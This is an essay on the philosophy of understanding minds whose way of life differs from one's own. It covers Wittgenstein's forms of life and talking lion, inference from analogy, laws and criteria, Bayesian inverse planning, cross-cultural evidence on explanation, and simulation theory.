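# Understanding Minds with a Different Way of Life: Inference, Simulation and Immersion

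## What it means to understand a very different mind

Understanding other minds is a topic in the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of the social sciences. It concerns how an interpreter, anyone trying to make sense of another creature, can find out what that creature thinks, wants and feels, and why it acts as it does. People usually manage this with their families and neighbours without noticing. It becomes difficult when the other's life is very unlike the interpreter's own, as it usually is for anthropologists, historians, people who study animals and, more recently, people who study AI systems.

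Much of the modern discussion goes back to a few lines by Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge. They appear in what editors long printed as Part II of his *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. Wittgenstein imagines a traveller who arrives in a strange country with entirely strange traditions, masters the language, and still does not understand the people. He adds that the problem is not that we don't know what they are saying to themselves, and writes, "We can't find our feet with them." The much more famous sentence "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it" appears two remarks later.

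### Ways of life

The traveller knows the vocabulary and grammar but does not understand the local way of life, the shared activities, reactions, needs and standards within which a creature's words and acts make sense. Wittgenstein called this a "form of life" (*Lebensform*), a term he did not coin. In *Forms of Life*, Hacker (2015) traces the word back to about 1800 and finds German authors applying it to heavenly bodies, crocodiles and the manners of polite society. He counts only three uses in the main part of the *Investigations*.

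Two of the three uses tie speaking to doing. Wittgenstein wrote that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life, because speaking is part of an activity. An order, for example, is an order only because of what people do before and after someone gives it. The third use concerns agreement. People who share a language agree in their form of life, which is different from agreeing in their opinions. Hacker explains this with measurement. Two people may both accept that a certain stick is a metre long, but this means nothing unless they also lay the stick against things and read off the length in the same way. If their results never matched, there would soon be no practice of measuring. So two people need a shared way of life in order to disagree, and they can share one while disagreeing about nearly everything.

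Scholars dispute whether a form of life is biological or cultural. Newton Garver held that there is one human form of life, which contrasts with that of dogs or cattle. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker held that there are many, which vary with culture and epoch. Moyal-Sharrock (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*, sides with Stanley Cavell and Gertrude Conway, who find in Wittgenstein both a single human form of life and, within it, innumerable forms of human life. All human beings take it for granted that people breathe, eat, sleep and feel pain, but only some take it for granted that there is a God or that a chicken's entrails show the future. Boncompagni's *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* also reviews a further dispute, between those who treat forms of life as a precondition of any meaning at all and those who treat them as part of natural history.

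One advantage of the two-level reading is that it explains why we can still hope to understand the people of the strange country. In another passage, Wittgenstein imagines an explorer among people whose language is quite unknown, and asks when the explorer would say that they gave orders, obeyed them or rebelled against them. He answers that we interpret an unknown language by reference to shared human behaviour. The explorer can start from hunger, fear and pain, and learn the local customs later. Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, argues similarly that there must be points of entrance, because otherwise nobody could even begin to understand a person with a different culture. Donald Davidson went further and argued that the idea of a total failure of understanding makes no sense.

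### The talking lion

Commentators have disagreed about what Wittgenstein meant when he wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, calls the reception of the remark "incredibly muddled". Wittgenstein was interested in creatures that people find alien, whichever these may be, so a reader who finds lions easy to understand can substitute another animal. Some readers have instead taken the remark as a claim about lions in particular. Read that way, it looks false, because zoologists find the communication of big cats quite intelligible, and one critic complained that Wittgenstein should have gone and watched some animals.

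Baker and Hacker read Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion as a point about what counts as speech. Given how lions live and behave, none of their noises could count as talking, and the talking lion of a fairy tale is really a human being in the shape of a lion. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, finds this plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein meant it, because people often build a sentence on an impossible condition and expect the listener to accept it. Someone who says "If I were you, I would stop smoking" is not making a point about personal identity. Hans-Johann Glock suggested instead that lions might have a language of growls and roars that humans could never learn because lions' way of life is too foreign. Schroeder objects that the German pronoun refers to the lion, not its language, and that Wittgenstein held elsewhere that people could not call noises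 a language if they could not learn to understand them.

Schroeder's own reading starts from Wittgenstein's manuscripts. In one early version, Wittgenstein says that the lion becomes an enigma through a certain kind of behaviour. In another, he goes straight on to say that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. On this reading, Wittgenstein is rejecting the idea that understanding someone means seeing what goes on inside their head. A lion that could speak could tell us what was within it, but we would find it as baffling as before. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill his predecessor's cubs, and Schroeder says that hearing him announce he was about to do so would hardly help us understand him.

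This reading has the best support in the texts, and it connects the lion with the strange country, where Wittgenstein expressly rules out hidden inner speech as the source of the difficulty. The example may slightly understate what a talking lion could tell us, though, because announcing what he is about to do is the least informative thing he could say. An interpreter would learn more from a lion who could answer questions about why another male's cubs matter to him, but would still have to learn about the rest of a lion's life to understand the answers.

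### Knowing that others have minds, and understanding them

Sandis separates two problems covered by the phrase "other minds". The first is how anybody can know that other people have thoughts and feelings. The second is how to understand them. Wittgenstein was confident about the first and, at least in private, very pessimistic about the second.

The first problem is the sceptic's suggestion that, for all anyone can tell, the people in the street are automata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes this "thick" doubt from the "thin", ordinary doubt about whether one has read a particular person correctly. Wittgenstein thought the thick doubt was empty. He pointed out that, in the normal use of the word "know", other people very often know when someone is in pain. In *The Mental Lives of Others*, Sandis (2025) explains that for Wittgenstein "other people have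 minds" is a "hinge", a rule that is neither true nor false and must be in place before anyone can say something true or false about what a given person thinks. Sceptics do not live by their doubt either. Sandis observes in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of others* that a philosopher may spend a lecture arguing that nobody can know that other people exist, and then mark down a student for not attending.

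The evidence for the pessimism comes largely from letters. Wittgenstein sent no condolences when the mother of his friend Piero Sraffa, an economist, died in the summer of 1949. When he did get in touch, Sraffa apparently heard him say that he had not written because the death meant nothing to him. Wittgenstein later protested that he had said, very clumsily, that this was *not* why he had failed to write. In August he told Sraffa that some people cannot make themselves understood to each other, and that to see why, one must consider the differences of "their whole lives" and not the few occasions on which they meet. He added in a postscript that people mislead one another by looking so alike, and that if some were shaped like elephants and others like cats or fish, nobody would expect them to understand each other much, which would be nearer the truth.

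Sandis concludes that the barrier between such people is biographical. More information does not remove it, because someone who "gets" a person can tell others any number of facts about that person without passing on the understanding. Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's pupil and translator, supposed that she had known him well but was very sure that she had not understood him.

The letters are limited evidence. Wittgenstein wrote them to one man as their friendship declined, and he set high standards for everything, as Sandis also notes. They concern "some people", not people in general. Drawing on Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees, Sandis adds that a lack of shared life cannot fully explain why two people fail to understand each other, because trying to talk is one of the ways people come to share a life. But the distinction between the two problems does not depend on the letters, since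 someone can be certain that another person has a mind and still have no idea what that person is up to.

### Kinds of difference

Lives can differ in several ways, and some differences leave an interpreter with much less to go on than others. A difference in beliefs is the mildest. Someone who thinks the earth is flat may share almost everything else with an interpreter who does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* uses this example to show how easily people can imagine holding a belief, even one they have never held.

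A difference in standards of reasoning goes deeper, because it affects what each side would accept as a reason to change a belief. Suppose a community judges whether a journey will go well by reading a chicken's entrails. A visitor who points out that earlier forecasts failed may find that the community doesn't count those failures against the method in the way the visitor expected. The two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, so learning more about chickens will not resolve their disagreement.

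Minds can also differ in their concepts. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of North America, said of the time after the buffalo went away that "nothing happened". Things did happen in a historian's sense of the word. Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* (2006), which Sandis discusses, explores the possibility that Plenty Coups meant it literally. Perhaps the acts that had counted as events in a Crow life no longer made sense once that life had gone, so nothing could count as happening any more. Lear does not claim to know whether this is right. The remark fits many interpretations, some of them superficial, and knowing what each word means is not enough to choose between them.

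Differences in the senses raise another difficulty. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who grows up in a black and white room and so does not know what it is like to see red. She also seems unable to imagine another person's experience of red, whatever else she knows about that person. Thomas Nagel's bat is the best-known nonhuman example.

Finally, the other creature may have a different body. Glock's example is a spherical Martian. He holds that people can understand an alien language only if they share patterns of behaviour with its speakers, and that these patterns presuppose common needs, emotions and perceptual capacities. Wittgenstein's explorer could not begin to interpret the language of a sphere that does not flinch, reach for food or turn towards a noise. Sandis takes an example from the television series *Futurama*. Two aliens watch an episode of *Friends* and laugh at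 all the jokes, then one asks, "Why does Ross, the largest friend, not simply eat the other five?" They have followed much of the episode but do not understand how people live together.

This order is only a rough guide to how hard it will be to understand somebody. Wittgenstein and Sraffa had the same kind of body, the same senses and, for years, a great deal to say to each other. A person can also understand someone completely in one respect and not at all in another. They may fully grasp a friend's politics but see no appeal in the music that friend likes.

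### Three questions about one knight

In 1958, Peter Winch, a British philosopher of the social sciences, used the figure of a medieval knight. Suppose such a knight challenges a friend to combat over a small discourtesy, with nothing to gain by it. A modern reader can follow every word of the challenge and still be as lost as the traveller in the strange country.

How people in fact make sense of such a man is a question for psychology, and experiments can help to answer it. What justifies an interpretation is a separate question. If one historian says that the knight fought for his honour and another that he fought out of hidden hatred, they need some way of deciding between the two accounts, regardless of how each historian arrived at theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the recent debate about everyday "mindreading" is about mechanisms, whereas the older debate about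 empathy in the human sciences was about justification. Confusing the two can lead someone to conclude that imagining oneself in another person's place justifies an interpretation because people rely on it, or that people don't rely on it because it justifies nothing.

Schroeder finds at least three accounts of what counts as understanding another mind in Wittgenstein's remarks and the examples around them. The first is that the interpreter can predict what the other will do. This is useful, but an interpreter can predict behaviour without making sense of it. In a Monty Python sketch, nobody understands a bed salesman who puts a bag over his head whenever he hears the word "mattress", although he does it every time. The second is that the interpreter finds the behaviour reasonable, meaning they see how it serves the other's aims. The third and most demanding is that the interpreter can "follow"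 the other, in the sense of being able to imagine doing the same. Schroeder thinks this requires some real agreement in taste and moral attitude, which is why people with different senses of humour struggle to understand each other even when each can tell that the other is joking.

A neighbour who had seen a dozen such quarrels could have predicted the knight's challenge. A historian who knows what a slight did to a man's standing may come to find it reasonable. It is less clear that many modern people could follow the knight in Schroeder's strongest sense, or that a historian who could not do so would have failed to understand him. Nobody can become the other person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so understanding cannot require it. Interpreters always work from their own point of view and have to keep in mind how it differs from the other person's.

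### Explaining and understanding

The main methods descend from a nineteenth-century argument about whether the study of human affairs needs a method of its own. The German historian Johann Gustav Droysen wrote that the aim of historical research is to understand rather than to explain, and by explaining he meant deriving an event by inference. Wilhelm Dilthey, the philosopher who did most to develop the contrast, wrote that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". Droysen and others in his tradition never relied on imagination alone. They also expected the historian to check the reliability of the sources and the linguistic norms of the period.

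Inference is close to what Droysen called explaining. The interpreter observes what someone does and uses rules, a theory or recognised signs to draw a conclusion about that person's thoughts. In the knight's case, the interpreter would look for a generalisation about knights, or about people whose standing depends on the opinion of their equals, from which the challenge would follow.

In simulation, the interpreter uses his or her own mind as a model, imagines having the other person's beliefs and aims, and sees what follows from them. In this case, the interpreter would imagine believing that leaving a slight unanswered makes a man contemptible, and see whether the challenge then seems the thing to do.

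Inference and simulation can both go wrong when an interpreter does not know the culture in which people act. The interpreter may pick the wrong generalisation or imagine the wrong beliefs. Immersion addresses this difficulty by having the interpreter learn the way of life from within, either by taking part in it or by talking at length with those who live it. A historian studying a knight who died six hundred years ago cannot do this and has to rely on what the knight and his contemporaries left behind.

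## Inference from laws, theories and outward criteria

A historian who wants to know why the knight challenged his friend has records of what the knight did and said. To infer the knight's thoughts from these records, the historian needs something general that connects behaviour with thought. The oldest proposal starts with the interpreter's own mind, the only one they seem to know directly.

### The argument from analogy

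In 1865 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked how he knew that the people he saw walking and speaking had sensations and thoughts. In his own case, he said, something happens to his body, then he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. In other people he can observe only the bodily event and the behaviour, but one follows the other as regularly as it does in him. He concluded that other people also have the feeling in between, and compared his reasoning to Newton's when he identified the force that holds the planets in orbit with the force that makes an apple fall.

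The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out in four steps, which for anger would go as follows.

1. Another person goes red and shouts.
2. When the interpreter goes red and shouts, anger is the cause.
3. Behaviour that is similar on the outside has similar causes on the inside.
4. So anger is the cause of the other person's behaviour.

Critics objected that this argument generalises from a single case and that nobody could check its conclusion. A. J. Ayer replied to the first objection that each of us has observed the link between feeling and behaviour many times, in many settings. Alec Hyslop thought one case was enough but wanted to replace the third step, because similar effects can have different causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relied instead on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. If certain states of my body cause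 my feelings, the same states in another body should cause similar feelings there. This reasoning works better for another person than for a creature whose body is built differently.

The German psychologist Theodor Lipps raised a more basic objection in *The knowledge of other egos* (1907). He pointed out that people do not usually see their own faces when they are angry. An angry man feels his muscles tighten, but this feeling does not resemble the lines and colours he sees on somebody else's face. He knows what an angry face looks like because he has seen other people's, so he must have recognised anger in them before he could connect that look with his own anger.

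Lipps then supposed that a man had somehow seen his own face each time he was angry. Someone who has often seen smoke together with fire will expect fire when they next see smoke. By the same reasoning, this man should expect to feel angry himself when he sees an angry face. Usually he doesn't feel angry, so he could properly conclude only that such a face sometimes appears without anger. His experience does not give him the idea that somebody else is angry. He would already need the idea of another self, which the argument was supposed to supply.

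Wittgenstein made a similar point about the meaning of words. He wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that someone who knows what "pain" means only from their own pain must imagine another person's pain by modelling a pain they don't feel on one they do. Imagining a pain moving from their hand to their arm is different, because that pain would still be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the more penetrating criticism, because Wittgenstein saw that the problem comes from assuming that people learn mental words by looking inward. Lipps kept that assumption, so his own solution, an instinct for inwardly imitating what we see, has much the same problem.

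These objections seem decisive against analogy as an account of how anybody first gets the idea of another mind, but weaker against its everyday use. Someone who already knows that other people get angry can reasonably guess from their own temper what will annoy a colleague. Analogy is little help with the knight, however, since few modern historians have challenged a friend to combat over a discourtesy. A historian could compare the challenge with the nearest thing in their own life, perhaps a row at a party, but would then be assuming that the two experiences are alike, which is what they wanted to find out.

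### Explanation by general laws

The interpreter can reason from general laws instead of beginning with their own case. In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), the German-born philosopher Carl Hempel argued that general laws serve much the same function in history as in the natural sciences. Hempel and Oppenheim illustrated his model of explanation in 1948 with a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment and then rises. The explanation combines facts about the particular case, such as that the tube is made of glass and the water is hot, with laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together these imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

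An explanation of the knight's challenge would have the same form. The law might be that a man whose standing depends on the opinion of his equals will challenge anyone who slights him in front of them. The particular facts are that the knight was such a man and that his friend slighted him in front of the others. Together, the law and the facts imply that the knight would challenge his friend. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) also allows an inductive form, in which the law holds only for the most part, so the law and the facts make the challenge likely but do not imply it.

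Hempel left empathy only a small role. Imagining being the knight may help a historian come up with a good hypothesis, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument that an explanation has to give grounds for expecting the event. Historians who find that they would have issued the challenge too have learned something about themselves, but only evidence about men of the knight's type can show that such men generally act that way.

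William Dray, a philosopher of history who followed Collingwood, replied that we explain actions by reasons, and that reasons depend on principles about what a person ought to do in a given situation. Once we see that issuing a challenge was right by the knight's standards, we need no law about knights. Hempel answered that this explains at most why the knight should have issued a challenge. People often fail to do what they have good reason to do, so a historian still has to explain why this knight did it. Hempel's answer seems right, but it doesn't explain how a historian could recognise something as the knight's reason.

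In practice, finding laws that are both true and useful is the greater difficulty. Many men must have put up with a slight because they were ill, or afraid, or because the offender was a kinsman. A historian can add these exceptions to the law one at a time, but may end up with a law that applies to only a single case. A statistical law avoids this problem, but it still requires the historian to recognise a slight. A visitor from another century might hear one knight make a remark about another's horse and not realise that it was a slight.

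### Unstated theories

According to theory-theory, people understand each other by relying on general knowledge about minds, much of which they have never put into words, just as they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Suppose Anna sees a colleague running towards a bus stop where a bus is waiting. She draws on principles such as that people generally believe what they can see and do what they think will get them what they want. The colleague can see the bus, and running would make sense if he wanted to catch it, so Anna concludes that he wants to catch it. She may reach this conclusion instantly, without being aware of any steps.

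This claim is about how people in fact understand each other, whereas Hempel was concerned with what justifies an explanation. But the idea of a theory can also help with justification. In 1965, the American philosophers Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor compared mental states to particles that physicists cannot observe directly. Physicists believe in such particles because a theory that includes them is simple, plausible and good at predicting. Chihara and Fodor thought we could justify a claim about someone's thoughts in the same way, by the success of the whole system of explanation rather than by matching one piece of behaviour to one mental state. They suggested that children pick up this system while learning to talk, either because adults train them or because they have an innate capacity for it.

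A theory of this kind can cover more kinds of minds than analogy can. Robert Pargetter argued that if we believe in other minds because they best explain behaviour, we can also have grounds to believe in the minds of other species, even if they neither behave nor feel as we do. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone is not enough, and that people tacitly rely on what they know from their own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further concern that an account which treats mental states purely as explanations of behaviour may leave out what it is like to have them. For an interpreter, though, the most pressing question is where the theory came from, because a theory Anna learned among people who run for buses may serve her badly among knights.

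### Criteria and symptoms

On Chihara and Fodor's view, a groan is evidence of pain in roughly the way that a trail in a cloud chamber is evidence of a particle. Wittgenstein thought that some behaviour is more closely connected with mental words than that. He distinguished the criteria for saying something from its symptoms, and gave a medical example. Suppose that doctors define angina, in the old sense of a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says "I found the bacillus in his blood" then gives the criterion for angina, while one who says "his throat is inflamed" gives a symptom, which experience has shown to accompany the bacillus.

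He drew the same distinction for toothache. We learn the word partly when others draw our attention to what people with toothache do, such as holding their cheek. Suppose somebody discovers that a red patch appears on the cheek whenever people do this. They can then use the patch as a symptom of toothache, and cite the discovery if anyone asks why. But if someone asks why holding one's cheek should have anything to do with toothache, they have no earlier discovery to cite and must eventually answer that this is how people use the word.

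An outward criterion is therefore different from both proof and ordinary evidence. An actor can hold his cheek without having toothache, so the behaviour does not imply the pain. But we did not learn from statistics that people in pain tend to groan and hold the place that hurts. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the actor's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crispin Wright holds that criteria are defeasible. A person may reasonably say that Tom is in pain if Tom meets the criteria and the speaker knows of no evidence against it, although such evidence may emerge later. John McDowell holds that the actor only appeared to meet the criteria, and that anyone who really meets them must be in pain. On either view, an interpreter may mistake an actor for someone in pain. Wright's version is easier to use, because the interpreter can look for evidence that would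 defeat the claim.

Chihara and Fodor suspected that talk of criteria was a form of behaviourism, the view that to have a mind is just to behave in certain ways. They also thought it rested on a false choice between treating behaviour as a criterion of a mental state and treating it as a mere correlate, since behaviour might instead be something that a good theory explains. Wittgenstein did not think the line between criteria and symptoms was sharp. He remarked that doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and that this need not cause harm.

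The distinction matters to someone studying another way of life, even if it is blurred. Among knights, a man who threw down his glove was declaring that he would fight. A stranger who watched a dozen quarrels could work out that a fight tends to follow a thrown glove. The stranger would then have a reliable symptom of violence, but would not know that throwing the glove was a declaration.

Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe that has no games, who sit down at a board and go through the moves of a game of chess. He thought we would say that they were playing chess. He then imagines that the game is translated by fixed rules into yells and stamping, which the two people perform instead, and asks what right we would have to say that they were playing a game. An interpreter might have the complete translation and still not know whether they were playing a game. It would help to see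 whether anyone there minds losing, or objects when a player stamps out of turn.

### Working backwards from an act to an aim

Laws, theories and criteria often leave more than one interpretation standing. Cognitive scientists have developed a way of weighing the candidates that they call inverse planning. A planner starts with an aim and works out what to do. An interpreter goes the other way, starting from what someone did and asking which aim would have made that act likely. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

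P(aim | act) ∝ P(act | aim) × P(aim)

The probability of an aim given the act is proportional to the probability of the act given the aim, multiplied by the prior probability of the aim, which is how probable the interpreter thought the aim was before learning of the act. Suppose a historian thinks that knights usually fight for gain, and gives gain a prior of 0.8 and honour 0.2. A man defending his honour would very probably answer a small discourtesy with a challenge, while a man out for gain would seldom do so.

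| Aim | Prior | Probability of the challenge, given the aim | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The two products add up to 0.26, so the probability of honour is now 0.18 divided by 0.26, or about 0.69. The historian began by thinking honour unlikely and now thinks it more than twice as likely as gain. A more cynical historian who gave honour a prior of only 0.02 would reach about 0.16. If the knight issued a second challenge of the same kind, and the two were independent once the aim was fixed, the cynic's figure would rise to about 0.62, since evidence can overcome a low prior as long as the prior is not zero.

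If honour is not on the list, its prior is in effect zero, and zero multiplied by any number is zero. Suppose the historian considers only gain, with a prior of 0.8, and hatred, with a prior of 0.2, and thinks that a man who hated his friend would issue such a challenge with probability 0.3. After ten challenges the historian will be more than 99.99% sure that the knight acted out of hatred. But every challenge may have been about honour, in which case the added evidence has only made the historian more confident in the wrong answer that fits better.

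A careful historian might notice that something was wrong, because even if the motive were hatred, the probability of ten such challenges in a row would be only about six in a million. But they still would not know what the missing aim was. Adding a line for "some other aim" would not help much, since they would have to say how likely a challenge is given an aim they cannot describe. Even adding the word "honour" would not be enough, because the historian also needs the figure of 0.9, and to estimate it they must already know what a man who cares about his honour does about a small discourtesy. They have to get that knowledge from somewhere other than the theorem, which only shows how to combine it.

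### Two arguments that rules are not enough

All these methods rely on something general, which an interpreter could in principle write down as a rule. There are two main arguments that no set of rules could be enough for understanding another person. The first applies Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to interpreters.

1. An interpreter who understands people only by means of rules has to apply the rules to new cases.
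2. The words of a rule are compatible with more than one way of applying it to a new case, so they do not settle which way is correct.
3. A further rule about how to apply the first one would help only if the interpreter knew how to apply the further rule, and so on for any rule added after that.
4. So an interpreter who applies any rule correctly must at some point do so without another rule for guidance.

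For example, a historian may have the rule that a knight must answer a slight, but still have to decide whether greeting him second is a slight. The historian can add that a slight is anything that lowers a man in the eyes of his equals, but then has to decide whether being greeted second does that. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", which we see in what people actually do when they follow the rule or go against it. He writes that when he has run out of justifications, he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

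The argument looks sound, but it applies to every rule, including the rule for continuing the series 2, 4, 6, so it cannot show that inference is worse than the alternatives. Someone who tries to imagine the knight's point of view also has to judge, without a rule, which beliefs to take on. A theory-theorist can also reply that an unstated theory works as a cause in the brain, without anyone having to interpret it. Wittgenstein himself distinguished what causes people to follow a rule as they do from what justifies them. The argument is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to justify an interpretation completely by writing down every law and criterion it depends on.

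The other argument concerns the problem of deciding which facts are relevant, which philosophers call the frame problem. The name comes from early research on artificial intelligence, where programmers struggled to specify which facts a program should consider and which it could ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version of the argument by the philosopher Karsten Stueber, in roughly these steps.

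1. A belief and a desire count as a person's reason for acting only in the light of the other things the person believes and wants that bear on the situation.
2. Which other beliefs and desires bear on it changes from one situation to the next, and almost any of them might.
3. No finite list could say in advance, for every situation, which ones are relevant.
4. So an interpreter who can tell what someone's reasons are must be relying on something other than such a list.

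A knight who has been insulted wants to keep his good name and believes that a challenge will protect it. This looks like his reason for issuing one until we learn that the offender is his lord's son, or that the knight has sworn to keep the peace until Easter. The colour of his horse would probably make no difference, unless the insult was about the horse. Nobody could list beforehand every fact that might matter. Stueber concludes that the interpreter has to re-enact the other person's thinking.

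The third premise is the weakest, though it is still very plausible. It rests largely on the failure of attempts to write such a list, and a long record of failure does not prove that one cannot be written. Getting from this premise to re-enactment also requires further argument, because an interpreter might have some other ability that does not depend on a list.

### Learning criteria that one cannot state

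Both arguments are about rules that someone has stated. A defender of inference can reply that people often learn to recognise things without being able to say how. Wittgenstein describes teaching the word "same" to someone without that concept. The teacher shows the pupil the same colours and shapes, gets them to continue a pattern, and responds with agreement, rejection or encouragement. Wittgenstein insists that the teacher does not "communicate less to him than I know myself". He also mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and asks whether we should deny that they calculate.

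A squire would have learned about slights by seeing which remarks led to trouble, making some mistakes, and being laughed at or beaten for them. Eventually he could tell at once that a remark about a horse was an insult, though he could not have written down the rule. He could also tell which of a man's other commitments mattered in a quarrel. Computer programs trained on examples now do much of this kind of sorting without a written list, which is some evidence that the ability need not depend on re-enacting anyone's thoughts.

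This reply answers both arguments fairly well, but it makes the historian's judgement harder to check. Hempel's model was attractive partly because a historian could state the law and other people could check it. If the historian simply sees that the remark was an insult, people who do not see it have less to examine, although they can still test the historian's judgement on other cases. The reply also depends on the learner having had the right examples and, just as important, correction. The squire lived among people who told him when he was wrong, whereas a historian who reads accounts of a hundred quarrels has no knight to correct a misreading.

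### Peoples who rarely explain behaviour by mental states

People learn to explain behaviour in different ways in different places. Lavelle (2019), in *The impact of culture on mindreading*, reviews evidence that people in a number of cultures seldom mention mental states when they explain what someone did, and that in some Pacific Island societies it is taboo to talk about them. This evidence makes Fodor's view look too simple. He wrote in 1989 that there is "no human group that doesn't explain behaviour by imputing beliefs and desires", and added that he would not believe an anthropologist who claimed to have found one.

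In one of the better-known comparisons, published in 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller asked Hindu Indians and North Americans to describe and explain two good and two bad things that someone had done. The Indians more often mentioned circumstances, for instance that a man who failed to pay was out of work. The Americans more often mentioned character traits, such as being self-absorbed. The Indian tendency was stronger among adults than among children of 8, 11 and 15, which suggests that people acquire it as they grow up.

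Miller then gave American students some of the Indian stories, after changing details such as rupees to dollars. In one, a lawyer is riding a motorcycle to court when his passenger falls off. He takes the passenger to hospital but leaves for court before hearing how bad the injury is, and the passenger later dies. An American explained that the lawyer was "obviously irresponsible". A Hindu adult said that the lawyer had a duty to be in court for his client, that he might have been nervous or confused, and that the passenger might not have looked so badly hurt.

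Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found a similar contrast in newspaper reports of two mass shootings in the United States, one by a Chinese graduate student and one by an Irish-American postal worker. American papers wrote about the killers' tempers and mental instability, while Chinese-language papers wrote about a bad relationship with an adviser and the pressures on top students. The evidence is weaker than Miller's because it covers only two crimes and newspapers have their own conventions about what to print.

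None of this shows that there are people who never think about what others want or believe. The Hindu adult mentioned that the driver might have been nervous, and someone who obeys a taboo on discussing other people's thoughts may still have views about them. Lavelle distinguishes folk psychology, people's everyday understanding of minds and the explanations they give, from mindreading, the mental processes by which they attribute psychological states to others. There is growing evidence that people mindread without being aware of it, and people everywhere can tell intentional from unintentional behaviour. But Lavelle argues that culture affects these processes as well as the explanations people give. If so, a theory-theorist cannot dismiss the differences as mere manners.

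A modest form of Fodor's claim may therefore be true, namely that people everywhere attribute some mental states to each other. It is much harder to believe that they all use the same theory, with the same generalisations and favourite explanations. An interpreter who relies on "common sense" about minds, such as the belief that children try harder at tasks they have chosen themselves, may be relying on the common sense of one place. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Anglo-American children did try harder at puzzles they had chosen, but Asian-American children tried harder at puzzles they thought a parent had chosen for them.

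Outward signs can mislead in the same way. Researchers from North American universities tended to take strict parenting as a sign of an authoritarian attitude. Ruth Chao argued in 1994 that they were missing what strictness means in Chinese families, where the word *guan* means "to govern" but also "to care for" or "to love". Many Iranian mothers respond to a child's bad behaviour by silently ignoring it. An outsider might think the mother has not noticed or does not mind, when she is actually annoyed and is showing self-control by hiding it.

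## Simulation: thinking another person's thoughts

An outsider who sees an Iranian mother ignore her child's bad behaviour could learn the rule that silence there often means annoyance. The outsider could also try to imagine being her, annoyed with the child but believing that a parent who shows anger has lost her self-control, and then decide what to do. Keeping quiet might seem the obvious choice, even to someone who had never heard of the rule.

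This is simulation. When an interpreter wants to know what somebody will do, it has four steps.

1. The interpreter takes on the other person's beliefs and aims in imagination.
2. The interpreter sets aside any beliefs and aims of their own that the other person does not share.
3. The interpreter reasons from the imagined beliefs and aims to a decision, as if it were their own.
4. The interpreter attributes that decision to the other person.

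Explaining something a person has already done takes an extra step at the start. As Spaulding describes it in *Cognitive Empathy*, the interpreter first works back from the behaviour to beliefs and aims that could have produced it, and then simulates what someone with those beliefs and aims would do.

To understand why the knight challenged his friend over a small discourtesy, the historian imagines believing that the friend's remark has lowered him in front of his equals, and that a man who lets such a remark pass is contemptible. The historian also sets aside the modern belief that fighting over a remark is stupid. From this point of view a challenge seems called for, so the historian concludes that the knight issued it to keep his standing.

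Most of the work is finding out what to imagine. The historian can learn only from letters, chronicles and similar sources that the remark counted as a slight, or what happened to men who let slights pass. The historian also has to know which modern beliefs to set aside. A historian who remembers that the knight did not share our view of duels can easily forget that the knight may not have expected a court to protect his good name. Finally, the historian has to assume that the knight reasoned from his beliefs roughly as a modern person would.

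Setting aside one's own view also takes effort. Bricker, in *Thinking about past minds*, explains that people have to hold back their own belief that the earth is not hollow to think of someone as believing that it is. He suspects that historians may be more prone to failing to do this than people in everyday conversation, but he reports no experiments and calls for them to be done. For example, a historian who knows that the knight died in the fight may find it hard to imagine deciding without that knowledge.

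### Inner imitation and basic empathy

The idea that we understand others by using our own minds as a model owes much to Lipps. He took the German word *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", from the study of art, and the psychologist Edward Titchener translated it into English as "empathy" in 1909. Lipps thought that someone who sees an angry face instinctively tends to imitate it, and so feels some of the anger. Because people do not notice themselves imitating, they seem to see the anger in the other person's face.

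The phenomenological philosophers Max Scheler and Edith Stein accepted Lipps's criticism of the argument from analogy but rejected his alternative. Scheler thought we see joy in a smile or shame in a blush without first re-creating the feeling in ourselves.

Lipps's idea came back into favour when neuroscientists found that some of the same brain areas are active when a person watches an action and when they perform it. They found a similar overlap for emotions, and called the cells responsible mirror neurons. Stueber calls this mirroring basic empathy. He thinks it lets people recognise emotions in faces and see a movement as having a goal, such as reaching for a cup.

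Critics reply that the brain may mirror an action only after it has worked out what the action is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an observer's response to another person's pain varies with how close the observer feels to that person and whether the observer thinks they deserve it. This would be odd if the response simply copied the pain. In a review of Stueber's *Rediscovering Empathy*, the philosopher Janet Levin suggests that people might learn to see anger directly without mirroring it, just as a trained scientist can see what a beginner has to infer. If so, mirroring may be just one quick way of recognising anger.

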